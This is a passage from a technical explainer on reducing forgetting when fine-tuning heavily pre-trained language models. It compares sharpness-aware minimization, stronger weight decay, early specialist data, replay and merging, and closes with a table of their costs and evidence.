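Rounding OLMo-2-1B's weights to 4 bits also did 40% less damage with SAM than with AdamW. About four fifths of that advantage came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Rounding lowered the GSM8K score from 44.0 to 21.6 with AdamW, and from 42.5 to 35.2 with SAM.

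A version that needs less compute may be possible. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* describes a method that chooses the uphill direction from the previous step's gradient, so it needs only one new gradient per step after the first. However, it is built on Muon, and the Muon-based methods caused more forgetting than AdamW in the fine-tuning test on Pythia-70M mentioned earlier.

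### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay, which is unrelated to learning-rate decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. As part of each update, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, usually 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by about 3% over 1,000 steps, or by about 26% if λ were 1. Gradient updates counteract this shrinkage in weights that are useful to the model.

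In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay values (λ), then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. On the reasoning tasks, the best λ was 1 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. The base model with the lowest loss doesn't always perform best after fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per parameter, for example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the base model's loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved its results after fine-tuning.

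Stronger weight decay needs no additional computation, but it may not reduce forgetting. Han and colleagues measured performance only on the new tasks. They also found that models trained with stronger weight decay fitted their training text less closely, which they link to forgetting more of it. The shift in the best weight decay strength suggests that heavily trained models might benefit from less weight decay than lightly trained ones, but they leave heavily trained models for future work.

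### Putting specialist text in from the start

A developer who knows which specialism a model will need can include that text in pre-training. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested this at the data company DatologyAI. They used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. The main model had 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of pre-training, of which specialist text made up as much as 5%. A share of 2% meant repeating the collection about 13 times:

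> 200 billion × 0.02 = 4 billion specialist tokens
> 4 billion ÷ 300 million ≈ 13 passes

They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection. Models that had seen the specialist text early reached a lower loss on unseen specialist text (2.0% lower for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry). They also forgot less general text, although the early text had made little difference to their general loss before fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues explain that these models need less adaptation because they start fine-tuning with a lower specialist loss. In the music experiments described earlier, Feng and colleagues likewise found that early exposure makes an ability last longer.

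Replay in the second stage did not make up for leaving specialist text out of the first. On music, 10% replay helped a model trained this way, but the model still did worse than one trained with early specialist text and no replay.

Small datasets are a problem because the model sees the same data too many times. With 30 million tokens of music, it was better to wait until after the first 180 billion tokens of pre-training, then make music 1% of the mix for the last 20 billion. With 3 million tokens, the model overfit even on this schedule.

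The method is expensive because each specialism needs a new pre-training run. Baek and colleagues compare it with fine-tuning a ready-made 3-billion-parameter model, which is cheaper to adapt but costs more to run. They estimate that the specially trained 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper overall after about a trillion tokens of use. It also did better than the larger model on proofs, but on chemistry it closed only 23% of the gap between ordinary models of the two sizes.

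### Do the remedies remove the effect of long pre-training?

A remedy that reduces forgetting in every model can keep a longer-trained model from ending up worse than a shorter-trained one, even if the longer-trained model still forgets more. In a hypothetical example, continued pre-training raises a shorter-trained model's loss from 3.50 to 3.60 and a longer-trained model's from 3.40 to 3.80. If a remedy cuts both increases to a quarter of their size, the models end at 3.525 and 3.50. The longer-trained model still forgets four times as much, but it now has the lower loss.

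Few teams have tried these remedies on models that differ in the length of their pre-training. The table includes results from earlier sections:

| Remedy | Main cost | Largest model tested | Tests at different lengths of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller learning rate | Trial runs, and less learning on some tasks | 14 billion parameters | Reversals remained in 60-million-parameter models |
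| Replay | 1/(1 − ρ) times the steps | 15 billion, on mostly familiar text | Reduced the decline in OLMo-1B |
| Merging | Almost none | 70 billion | None |
| Starting before the decay | Developer must publish an earlier checkpoint | 150 million | None |
| Sharpness-aware pre-training | Double the computation, or about 10% more if used late | 1 billion | No reversal in 60-million-parameter models |
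| Stronger weight decay | Sometimes a slightly worse base model | 4 billion | 20 and 140 tokens per parameter, new task only |
| Early specialist text | A new pre-training run | 3 billion | Less forgetting at 40 to 200 tokens per parameter |

A lower learning rate alone doesn't always prevent a reversal. The small AdamW models that Watts and colleagues trained longest often ended up worse on general text than those trained for less time, even at the best fine-tuning settings. Joshi and colleagues tested far larger models, several of them very heavily trained, but had no shorter-trained versions for comparison, so their results show only that the losses can be small.

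The evidence for replay is better, because both constant replay and a gradual switch to the new text reduced the decline in OLMo-1B. But when Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to their heavily trained 6-million-parameter model, they found that replay has limits in very small models.

Merging probably reduces forgetting without removing the difference between more and less sensitive models. Under the simple formula above, a given α cuts every model's forgetting by the same proportion, so a more sensitive model would still lose more. Its developer could choose a smaller α, but would then keep less of the new learning.

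Pre-training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) comes closest to acting on the cause. In the 60-million-parameter models, its advantage over AdamW grew as pre-training went from 12 to 192 billion tokens, or about 3,200 per parameter. On the datasets where AdamW models eventually got worse with more pre-training, the SAM models kept improving. Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning still rose with SAM, but more slowly, so the SAM models might also get worse with even longer pre-training. At 1 billion parameters, Watts and colleagues started from a single checkpoint, and nobody yet knows whether the advantage grows with longer pre-training at that size.
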